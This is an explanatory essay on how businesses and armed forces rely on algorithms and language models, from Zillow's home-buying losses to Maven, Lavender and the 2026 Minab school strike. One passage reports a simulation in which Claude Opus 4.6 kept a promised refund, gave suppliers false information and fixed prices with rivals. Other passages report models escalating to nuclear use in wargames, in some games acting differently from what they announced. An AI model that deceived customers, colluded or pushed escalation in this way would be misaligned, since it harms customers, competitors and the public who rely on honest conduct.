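Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032. The investors say that Zillow tried to recover some of the extra cost by ordering fewer repairs and paying contractors less, and that many contractors then refused the work. Unrepaired homes piled up while the market cooled. Fortune (2021) reported that year-on-year sales of homes under $250,000 were flat in May but down 23% in September. It also reported that a Bank of America sample of over 300 Zillow homes showed that the company had overpaid in some cities.

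In mid-October Zillow stopped signing new contracts and blamed a shortage of renovation workers. Two weeks later it announced that it would close the business. Zillow Group (2021) wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million for the third quarter, or about $31,000 for each home it bought that quarter. That was 8% of its average resale price.

It also expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter. According to Zillow Group's year-end results, the losses were smaller, so the company had misjudged the market again, this time too pessimistically. Write-downs for the whole year came to $407.9 million. The division that included Zillow Offers lost $881.5 million before tax, after losing $320.3 million in 2020.

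Zillow cut about a quarter of its staff. Michigan Public put its workforce at more than 6,400 and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) at roughly 8,000, so about 1,600 to 2,000 people lost their jobs.

### The model or the managers

Barton said house prices had proved far more unpredictable than Zillow had anticipated. The investors say people overrode the model to buy more homes. No court has yet decided which account is right, but Zillow does not seem to dispute that the overlays existed. It argued on appeal that it first revealed them on 9 and 17 November 2021, after the period covered by the lawsuit.

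The result per home worsened by 11 to 13 percentage points between the second quarter and the fourth-quarter forecast. If the overlays added 4 to 8 points to the purchase price, they account for a third to three-quarters of the change. Slower price growth and the cost of holding unsold homes would have to explain the rest.

Barton's explanation is therefore incomplete, but forecasting was a real problem. When a company buys thousands of homes, its errors about individual houses tend to average out to a steady amount that it can allow for. An error about the whole market affects every home at once, as the shared factor M did in the mortgage formula. Managers added the overlays because the forecasts had been too low in the spring. By the time the homes were ready to sell, the prices paid with the overlays were too high.

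The investors' case is unusual because they accuse Zillow of delegating less to its algorithm than it claimed. In August 2021 the company credited its growth to better pricing models and strong demand. The judge thought such statements could mislead if human adjustments to the algorithm's output were really setting the prices, according to Shearman's *Western District Of Washington Largely Declines To Dismiss Putative Class Action*. On 5 October 2026 the US Supreme Court declined to review the decision that let the investors sue as a group, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Zillow Group, Inc. v. Jaeger* (2026). Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* reports that the trial is due in September 2027.

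### Opendoor

Opendoor and Offerpad had entered the business before Zillow and stayed in it after Zillow left. In August 2022 Opendoor lost money on 42% of the homes it resold, according to a Bloomberg report described by Inman (2025), which cited an analysis suggesting that Opendoor's algorithm had not kept pace with the market. The company's shares fell more than 94% between December 2020 and November 2022, according to PYMNTS.

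Opendoor's investors made much the same complaint as Zillow's. They alleged that the company had advertised a powerful AI pricing system but relied on a more manual process, which left it as exposed to a falling market as any other firm. Real Estate News (2025) reported that Opendoor denied wrongdoing and agreed to pay $39 million to settle. A judge gave the settlement final approval in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Opendoor's $39 Million Investor Settlement Gets Final Court Nod* (2026).

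Opendoor survived, and sold 2,946 homes in the first quarter of 2025. Buying homes with the help of a model is evidently possible, but neither company's model protected it when the market turned. Zillow's early exit looks better in hindsight, because by early February 2022 it had sold or agreed terms for more than 85% of the homes it had to dispose of, six months before Opendoor's bad August.

### Amazon's hiring tool and a seat on the board

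Amazon abandoned a model before giving it much authority. In 2014 its engineers began building a tool to rate job applicants from one to five stars. They trained it on CVs the company had received over the previous ten years, most of them from men. By 2015 they had found that it marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", according to a 2018 Reuters investigation.

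The engineers removed the effect of particular words but could not be sure that the tool would not discriminate in other ways. The tool also recommended unqualified people, and Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. Reuters's sources said that recruiters had looked at the ratings but never relied on them alone, while Amazon said that its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates. By either account, Amazon found the fault by testing before the tool had decided anyone's application, so the case is a poor example of a machine deciding whom to hire.

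The same year that Amazon started its project, a Hong Kong venture capital firm called Deep Knowledge Ventures announced that an algorithm, VITAL, had joined its board and would vote on investments. VITAL analysed data on biotechnology companies, including their finances and clinical trials. The vote was largely publicity. Software could not legally be a director, and the firm later described VITAL as an observer.

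But in 2017 Dmitry Kaminskiy, the firm's managing partner, said the directors had agreed not to invest unless VITAL's analysis supported it. If they kept to that agreement, the program had more power than a single vote would have given it, because it could block any deal, with or without a seat on the board.

### Asking ChatGPT about Nvidia

Unlike VITAL, which was built for one type of investment, a general language model can advise a manager on almost anything, and the manager may have no record of how well it has done on similar questions.

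For *Research*, a Harvard Business Review article, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast the chipmaker Nvidia's share price a month ahead. Some then consulted ChatGPT, and the others talked to their peers. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and confident, and their forecasts became less accurate, while the other group became more cautious and its forecasts improved.

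The result on accuracy is weak evidence. Every forecast concerned the same company over one month, so 300 people provided far fewer than 300 independent tests. If Nvidia's shares had jumped, the optimists would have looked like the better forecasters. The changes in optimism and confidence are more informative, because they don't depend on what the shares did next. But the study used a version of ChatGPT available in 2025 or earlier, and a newer one might give more cautious advice.

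Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have projected past trends forward and that the managers may have deferred to it as an authority. They also suggest that people in a group may hold back for fear of looking naive. Their experiment can't separate these explanations, but other researchers have tested the first one directly.

### A language model's own forecasts

In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the past 12 weeks of returns for ten unnamed shares and asked it to rank them for the following week. They repeated this for 1,283 sets. Removing the names mattered because the model's training data might have included the shares' later returns.

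GPT-4o tended to rank shares highly when they had recently done well. Over such short periods, a good week for an individual share is more often followed by a poor one, so GPT-4o's rankings were slightly worse than random ones. People who had ranked the same shares in a forecasting contest made a similar mistake.

The researchers then chose 500 cases at random from 1926 to 2023. For each, they gave the model ten years of one share's monthly returns and asked it to forecast the next month's return, with a range that should contain the actual return 80% of the time.

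| | History supplied to the model | GPT-4o's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 1.38% | 2.0% | 1.12% |
| How often the 80% range contained the actual return | 78% | 69% | – |

A return of 2.0% a month compounds to about 27% a year, and 1.12% to about 14%, so an investor who relied on the forecasts would have expected almost twice the actual gain. The model's range was also too narrow, missing 31% of outcomes when it should have missed 20%. Most of the misses were gains above its high estimate, because the forecasts, although too high on average, did not allow for the occasional share that rises sharply.

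The history column shows that a simple method would have done better. The researchers got 78% by sorting the old returns and cutting off the top and bottom tenths, which a clerk could do with a spreadsheet. Earlier research, however, found that chief financial officers' ranges were much further off than GPT-4o's.

Better instructions reduced GPT-4o's tendency to follow recent trends by about 30% at most. The most successful method told the model to consider the main findings of a well-known paper on investors' forecasting errors, then rewrite its own instructions. The fault was not limited to OpenAI's model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro followed recent trends in much the same way when Chen and colleagues asked them about the whole American share market. All three models date from 2024 or 2025. A manager who uses a newer model can avoid much of the problem by having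 it run the calculation on the historical data instead of asking it for a judgement.

### The Boston consultants

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* covers a wider range of business advice than forecasting. In 2023 its researchers randomly divided 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group into three groups and gave them realistic tasks. One group worked without AI, one used the April 2023 version of GPT-4, and one used GPT-4 after watching videos and reading documents on how to use it well.

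About half of the consultants developed a new shoe through 18 short tasks, such as proposing ideas, dividing the market into segments and writing a press release. The others advised an imaginary chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. Their spreadsheet seemed complete, but their notes from interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the answer. The researchers had designed this case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without careful guidance.

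| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe: average quality, out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe: tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brands: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brands: persuasiveness, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Brands: time taken | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |

On the shoe task, GPT-4 improved the work of both strong and weak consultants, and the weaker ones gained more. Footwear designers later confirmed the improvement without knowing which group each answer came from.

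In the brand case, GPT-4 nearly doubled the share of wrong recommendations, and the share was highest in the group that had been trained to use it. The difference between the two GPT-4 groups could be due to chance, but the training did not appear to reduce errors. It covered how to use GPT-4 effectively, whereas Skitka's successful training taught students how people go wrong when they rely on an aid. The trained consultants also spent the least time on the case, which is consistent with checking less.

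The persuasiveness scores are a bigger worry for an executive who reads such advice. Graders who didn't know the correct answer judged how clear and well supported each argument was. Wrong recommendations prepared with GPT-4 scored roughly 7, and correct ones prepared without it scored about 6. An executive who chose between them by the quality of the writing would often pick the wrong brand.

The experiment does not show how often consultants meet problems of this sort, because the researchers built only one and designed it so that the model would fail. It also did not test a current model, which would probably connect the interviews with the spreadsheet. The more lasting finding is that the consultants could not tell which task GPT-4 would do badly. A firm that upgrades its model will have fewer tasks that the model does badly, but its staff may also be less alert when one comes up.

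### Models in charge of a company

Other researchers have let a language model make the decisions itself. In 2024 Hamza Mudassir and colleagues at the University of Cambridge had GPT-4o and 344 people, including students and senior bank executives, each run a simulated car company. Players had to increase the company's value without being dismissed by a virtual board. GPT-4o beat the best human players on almost every measure, designing cars that suited the market and controlling costs closely, but the board dismissed it sooner than it dismissed the best students. GPT-4o had tuned the company to existing conditions and coped badly when demand suddenly collapsed.

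A game of this kind suits a model because all the facts are given as clean figures and the product always behaves as described. A real business is harder, even a tiny one. In 2025 Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. It found suppliers and took orders competently, but it lost money. Staff talked it into discounts, it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist.

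Anthropic later gave the shop newer models, better records of its stock and costs, and a procedure for checking prices before making an offer. The shop then made money in most weeks. Because Anthropic made these changes together, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the newer models. Anthropic gave considerable credit to the procedures.

Andon Labs also runs a simulation in which a model manages a vending machine business for a year, starting with $500. In February 2026 it reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had finished with about $8,000 on average, the best result so far. Andon Labs had instructed the model to do whatever it took to maximise the final balance. The model promised a customer a refund but kept the money, and it gave suppliers false information about rivals' prices. In a version with competing machines, it agreed prices with the other operators.

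In the car game, GPT-4o handled a crisis badly, a weakness that a better model might well overcome. Claude Opus 4.6 was competent, but its conduct would have exposed a real company to complaints and, for the price agreement, possibly to prosecution. No real customer lost anything, and the extreme instructions made this behaviour more likely. But companies do tell managers to maximise profit, and a board that looked only at the bank balance would have been very pleased with Claude's results.

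### Deloitte's refund

In October 2025 Deloitte agreed to repay Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations part of a fee of about A$440,000. The firm had reviewed the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The published report cited academic works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment.

Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors because the report credited a colleague with a book Rudge had never heard of. Deloitte issued a corrected version, in which it disclosed that its staff had used GPT-4o. The department said the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed.

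If the recommendations still stood without the false references, those references had never supported them. Readers of the original could not have known this, because the false citations looked the same as real ones.

Newer models invent fewer references, but the invented references were also much easier to catch than the consultants' wrong choice of brand. Someone at Deloitte or the department could have discovered that a cited book didn't exist by searching a library catalogue, while finding the better brand required working through the case again.

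## Military systems that recommend targets and plans, 2017 to 2025

Since 2017 armed forces have used programs to judge whether a satellite image shows a tank and whether a man belongs to an armed group. An analyst who doubts the first judgement can look at the image again. Checking the second is more like checking the Boston consultants' choice of brand, because the analyst has to go back through the intelligence about the man. Armed forces have also tested programs that draft battle plans, and researchers have tested how language models behave in a simulated nuclear crisis.

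### From sensors to a list of targets

Target recommendation systems speed up the kill chain, the sequence of identifying, reviewing, approving and striking a target. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, describes Maven, the main American system. It merges drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. Computer-vision models, which learn to recognise objects from labelled pictures, put a yellow box around each possible target, and an analyst confirms or rejects the identification. Another algorithm ranks the aircraft or launchers that could hit the target, using factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. An officer chooses one and orders the strike, and the same screen later shows the damage.

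A system that looks for people instead of vehicles can use a scoring model. The model compares an intelligence service's records on each person with what the service knows about members of an armed group, and gives the person a score. Somebody then chooses a cut-off, as a lender does, and everyone above it goes on the target list.

Formally, these systems only support decisions, because a person approves every strike. But that person mostly sees what the program has put forward. An officer can reject a box the program has drawn around the wrong vehicle, but may not notice that a clinic next door is missing from the map.

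### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. A week into the first combat trials, in late 2017, the project's algorithm could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. Google helped at first but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir, a data analysis company, became the main contractor.

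In tests that became public in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. These results were less favourable than earlier ones, but they don't show that Maven had got worse, because the tests probably used different images and objects.

A single accuracy figure also doesn't show how often a program misses tanks and how often it reports ones that aren't there. As with missile warnings, false alarms can outnumber correct detections when real targets are rare. If 100 of 10,000 vehicles are tanks, a program that finds 60 of them and mistakes 1% of the other vehicles for tanks will mark 159 vehicles as tanks, 99 of them wrongly. Analysts who are better than the program at recognising tanks should catch many of these errors if they have time to look.

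The Army developed Maven into a targeting system through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. In an early trial in 2020, a program searched satellite images of a base in North Carolina and suggested a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024). In the first full exercise, late that year, passing a target digitally to a Marine missile unit took more than 12 hours. Republic World's *US Army’s Scarlet Dragon Experiments Revolutionize Targeting with Maven Smart System* reports that the time later fell to under a minute.

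The best-known claim about staffing is that the corps's targeting cell, with about 20 people, matched the performance of a highly regarded American cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000. It comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers and contractors and watched one exercise in June 2023. The saving is probably real, since staff had previously carried information by hand between separate systems. But the comparison is between an exercise and a war, and it concerns efficiency, so it doesn't show that the smaller cell chose targets as well as the larger one did.

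Army leaders hoped Maven would let units make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to strike or dismiss. If 20 people shared that work, with one person making each decision, they would have 72 seconds per decision.

Soldiers in the exercises noticed that the algorithm became less accurate when the weather changed, and the developers improved it. Such corrections are easier to make in an exercise, where somebody knows where the practice targets are, than in a war, where a unit may never learn what was in the building it hit.

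Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, when the ceiling on Palantir's contract passed $1 billion. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. In November 2024 Palantir announced that it would bring Anthropic's language model, Claude, to classified networks. Analysts can use a language model to query the data in plain English and to suggest courses of action. After American forces used Maven in the Iran war of 2026, CSIS wrote that the system can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour. It gives figures for the speed, but no error rates from before and after Maven was introduced.

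### The Gospel and Lavender

Israel's army used at least two recommendation systems in the war in Gaza that began in October 2023. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, marks buildings and other structures, while Lavender marks people. The Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported that the Gospel produced targets "almost automatically", according to a summary in The Conversation.

Most of what is publicly known about Lavender comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*, a joint investigation with the news site Local Call published in April 2024. The journalist Yuval Abraham based it on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with such systems. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war. They also said that officers did not have to check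 why it had chosen someone or examine the underlying intelligence.

According to Fortune (2024), Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 based on how many characteristics they shared with known militants. The officers said the army knew that about 10% of Lavender's identifications were wrong. One said he typically spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure the target was a man.

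One officer could get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks, at 20 seconds each, but would need about nine years at half an hour each. The army evidently felt pressure to work faster before the war. According to Abraham, the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, wrote a 2021 book that proposed a machine to relieve the "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets.

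The Israeli military did not deny that Lavender existed, according to Nover's *Israel's lethal AI*. But it said the data was only advisory and people made the key decisions, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported. It also denied using AI to identify terrorists and said it reviewed targets carefully before strikes, according to *Questions Raised Over Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Bombing Campaign*, Sumability's summary of a CNN report.

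The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the military describes the formal procedure, in which an officer approves each target, and the sources describe how they carried it out. An officer who checks only that the target is a man is in practice accepting the program's classification of him as a militant. The six sources are anonymous, and Fortune could not verify what they said. Their account is strong evidence of how some officers worked early in the war, but weaker evidence about the whole army or the later months.

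### What a 10% error rate leaves open

If 10% of the 37,000 people Lavender marked were not militants, about 3,700 people were wrongly on the list. This is not an estimate of how many people the army wrongly killed. The 10% can't be the share of all civilians whom Lavender wrongly marked, because Gaza had about 2.2 million people and a 10% error rate among civilians would have put over 200,000 of them on the list.

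The number of misidentified people the army struck also depends on how many people on the list it attacked, where it set the cut-off and how many errors its officers caught. The table's figures for these factors are invented, but the 10% is not.

| Marked people struck | Share of the list that is wrong | Errors that review removes | Misidentified people struck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 10% | None | 500 |
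| 5,000 | 10% | Half | About 260 |
| 5,000 | 20%, after a lower cut-off | None | 1,000 |
| 15,000 | 10% | None | 1,500 |

Checking that the target is a man is closer to the first row than the second. It would catch the error if the system had marked a woman, but not if it had marked a man with only a loose connection to Hamas.

The 10% also depends on who counts as a militant. Fortune reports that the data used to train Lavender included some civil defence workers. If the army tested the system against the same kind of data, marking another civil defence worker as a militant would have counted as correct. The American Express test may have had the same weakness.

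People killed alongside a marked man do not count as errors by Lavender, so even a perfect list would not show how many civilians the strikes killed. According to the investigation, another system, called Where's Daddy?, alerted the army when a marked man had gone home, often to his family. If the army struck 5,000 men and killed an average of one other person each time, those 5,000 additional deaths would be ten times the number of misidentified men in the first row.

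### The Air Force's battle plans

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments, known as DASH, that compared plans made by people with plans made using software. Six companies and an Air Force team built the tools for each of the last two experiments. They built the DASH-2 tools in only two weeks.

| Experiment | Task | People alone | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1 | An earlier planning task | Not published | About seven times faster, with no more mistakes |
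| DASH-2 | Match weapons and aircraft to targets | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds |
| DASH-3 | Plan operations across air, sea, space and cyberspace | About 19 minutes, 48% of plans workable | Under 1 minute, 97% of the best tool's plans workable |

In the official account of the second experiment, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley described the software's accuracy as "on par" with people's. Henley also mentioned a case in which 70% of the recommendations were valid, and wrote that changing one algorithm would have raised this above 90%. Major General Robert Claude was more cautious in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). He said that some of the plans would not have worked and that their faults were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather.

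Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If 70% of 6,000 solutions are valid, 1,800 are not, and a person would need 100 hours to check all 6,000 at one minute each. A commander needs one good plan and perhaps a few alternatives. Once a program can produce those in seconds, a reliable way to discard bad plans is much more useful than further speed.

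The 97% and 48% come from Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the official account of the third experiment, held in September 2025. The gap is too wide to be luck, but the comparison favoured the software because it set the best tool's 97% against the 48% for human planners in general. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, also told Breaking Defense that the Air Force had chosen problems outside the planners' normal training and deliberately put them under stress (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, 2026).

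Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, and the people had trouble remembering them. The company with the best tool had rewritten the narratives and adjusted the spreadsheets so that its program could read them. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for use, and that drafting courses of action was just one of 13 steps in producing a plan that a force could execute.

Under those conditions, the experiment is good evidence that software can process a large, well-prepared set of facts faster than a tired officer can. It did not show whether the same officers could spot a faulty plan produced by the machine. Checking a plan may be easier than writing one, but people who produced workable plans less than half the time may not be good judges of them. Claude still expected to need a human in the loop for the foreseeable future.

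### Language models in simulated crises

People can check a battle plan against facts such as an aircraft's range. They have far fewer facts for checking advice on whether to threaten a rival state, so researchers have mostly measured how aggressive that advice is.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues put language models in charge of eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack. They tested five models, with ten games per scenario, and used the same model for all eight countries in each game. They scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use.

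All five models escalated, even in a scenario that began without a conflict, where GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. About 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions were nuclear, against 7% for GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training in following instructions and avoiding harm. Its output justified one nuclear attack with "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 did not use nuclear weapons in any scenario.

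In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model. Asking it to think about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57%. Reducing the randomness of its answers to almost nothing cut the score by 48%. They concluded that calls to restrict such models were premature.

Their result is useful to anyone who must use such a model, but it's less reassuring than they suggest. If fewer than 50 words can more than halve the aggression, a differently worded question could presumably raise it. The experiment also didn't measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a lower score doesn't mean better advice.

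### Payne's nuclear games

Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate simulation with newer models in *AI Arms and Influence*. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, against one another and against copies of themselves. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an action and then chose the one it would actually take, which could be different. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time.

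In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in limited strikes short of all-out war. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic attack, which could destroy the other country. No model made a concession, though eight of the options would have allowed one. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four against other models. With a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won six of eight against other models.

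The 95% sounds as if the models chose nuclear weapons almost every time, but it counts games and not decisions. The games lasted 329 turns in total, with two decisions per turn, or about 31 decisions per game. Suppose each decision has a 10% chance of being nuclear use, independently of the others:

chance of nuclear use in a game = 1 − 0.9³¹ ≈ 96%

The decisions in the games were not independent, because one nuclear strike tended to provoke another. But the calculation shows that a model could choose something other than a nuclear strike nine times out of ten and still produce the same headline. For a real crisis, the figure per game is arguably more important, since a single nuclear strike would be catastrophic.

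The rules also rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that chose the more aggressive action generally gained territory in proportion to how much more aggressive it was, and a large enough lead won the game. Both sides' forces suffered losses, but a leader who used nuclear weapons could still win. A model that played well would therefore escalate, regardless of what it might advise a real government.

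All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear action, and a rule that randomly simulated accidents escalated it to all-out war.

### Advice to real commanders

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, object that games played by models provide data about models, not people. Military wargames exist to study human judgement under pressure, they argue, and a model has no career, colleagues or fear. They also think it unsurprising that models escalate, because the published literature on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than accepting a limited defeat, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons.

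The objection rules out using these games to predict how two human governments would behave. It is a weaker reason to ignore them, because an armed force that plans to consult a model needs data about models. But Payne's models acted as heads of state, whereas a real commander would ask a model for options, discuss them with a staff and could reject them all. A closer test would compare commanders' decisions with and without a model's advice, as the experiments with West Point cadets did for a much simpler task.

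In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend an action to a named state, a task closer to an adviser's role. They used 151 scenarios written by specialists, 76 of them about escalation, and asked each model every question five times. In the escalation scenarios, between 8% and 23% of each model's answers recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons. Nearly all of these recommended only threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

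These rates are far lower than Payne's figures seem to imply, but the risk would accumulate in a long crisis. If a leader followed 31 of a model's recommendations, and each had a 1.9% chance of being a nuclear strike, the chance of at least one strike would be about 45%.

The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, although only the order of the options changed. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, which may reflect a real difference in strategy or just what people have written about the country. Jensen and colleagues also cite earlier research finding that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English.

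Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise doesn't cover the assessments and options those people are given. An adviser could at least ask the model the same question several times, with the options in a different order each time, and tell the commander if the answers differ.

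## The Iran war of 2026: a school strike and a false intelligence report

On 28 February 2026 the United States went to war with Iran and hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Its officers planned the strikes with Maven, a targeting system the Pentagon had been developing since 2017. One of the targets was a primary school in the southern town of Minab, which American intelligence still listed as a naval facility. That spring, a chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces prepared to board the ship.

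The Pentagon investigated the school strike but had apparently not published its findings by early December 2026. Details of the inquiry come from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously, and CNN's account of the ship also relies on unnamed sources. The satellite images of the school and the names of the dead are public.

### The strike on Minab

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school and its grounds shortly after 11 a.m. The staff had heard that war had started and were sending the children home. Many parents later said they had half an hour's notice or less.

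Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian deaths in war, has named 157 people who died, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. In April the prosecutor of Minab County announced a total of 156, replacing an earlier official figure of 168. Iranian claims in March were as high as 180, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026). Outsiders could not check those claims at the time, and AFP's *What we know about alleged strike on Iran school* (2026) reported that its journalists had been unable to reach the site. The Airwars count is the most reliable of these figures because its researchers looked for independent sources for each name and because it differs from the prosecutor's total by only one.

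No other country in the war uses Tomahawks. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. President Trump had blamed Iran, and in July he said that it might never be possible to say what happened. But an American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that a missile had struck the school's site. A UN fact-finding mission later found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

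### How a school stayed on the target list

The school building had once been part of a naval base belonging to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. It stood less than 100 yards from the base, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). Satellite images examined by The New York Times show that a fence separated it from the base at some time between 2013 and 2016. The nearby watchtowers came down, three public entrances opened, and a sports field appeared on the asphalt. An outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017, according to a Washington Post investigation carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The school also had its own website, according to *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, a Reuters report in The Business Standard.

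The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies American commanders with information about possible targets, still classed the building as military. Its main targeting database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual updates. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the database's "long-standing deficiencies". The replacement is years behind schedule. A Pentagon targeting manual revised in April 2026 still treats MIDB as the authoritative source for both target lists and no-strike lists, which record places that forces must not hit. One wrong classification could therefore put a school on a target list and keep it off the no-strike list.

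An intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 while looking at possible future targets in Iran, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), a Bloomberg report that relies on unnamed people familiar with the inquiry. The analyst recorded the changes in a digital tool that had no link to the targeting database, so the remark never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the same building several more times over the following years, but none of them updated its entry.

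Targeting staff were also using satellite images that nobody had updated for seven years, according to the same report. The old images can't be the whole explanation, because if that figure is right, they dated from about 2019, when the school's walls, entrances and sports field were already there. A newer image would have shown much the same school. Somebody still needed to check the image to see whether the label was still correct.

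The agencies knew that their entries could be badly out of date. In the mid-2010s, some of their targeting data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old. After relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, they set out to update several thousand targets there, and the critical ones alone took more than a year. Iran's navy had not been among the DIA's top priorities, so the entries on it were likely to have been neglected too.

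### The last days of February

Officials involved in the inquiry gave Bloomberg a fuller account, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*. They said that in the final days of February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. This left less time to finalise the target list. The Revolutionary Guard's navy was high on the list of US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the war.

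Staff entered the Minab site, still labelled as a Revolutionary Guard facility, into Maven with other possible targets, and it was among the targets recommended for the first day. In earlier conflicts, staff spent hours preparing such lists and assessing how each target served the operation's aims. Maven reduced much of this work to several minutes.

The site still had to go through later stages of review. Commanders could order an extra step called target vetting, in which officials examine new images and any disagreement about what a target is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it for the first day of a war would be "unthinkable". The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Centcom vetted targets before the war, but that it remains unclear whether it used this optional procedure.

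After an American drone strike killed 10 civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon built up teams that assessed the risk to civilians and looked for safer ways to strike. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of these teams. People with direct knowledge said that several lost about 90% of their staff, leaving fewer than 20 people, and that Centcom's team went from 10 people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because planners decided not to involve them. Their review was routine but not compulsory, and the officials could not say whether it would have raised doubts about the site. It might well have, since part of the specialists' job was to map the civilians around a target.

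The officials also said that some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven, expecting it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Nobody has explained why they expected this. Maven combines more than 150 sources of data, so a user might naturally assume that it has compared them with one another, when it may only have put them on the same screen. If Maven's entry for Minab came from MIDB, it was not additional evidence that the building was military, just as NORAD's display in 1980 was not separate evidence of an attack.

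The short timetable is a weaker excuse than it appears. Checking 1,000 targets for half an hour each would take 500 hours, which 63 analysts could do in one eight-hour day. According to The New York Times, two of the intelligence agencies have dozens or even hundreds of analysts working with the military commands. Half an hour would have been plenty of time to find a school that had its own website, though not to obtain and study new satellite images of every site.

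### People, data or Maven

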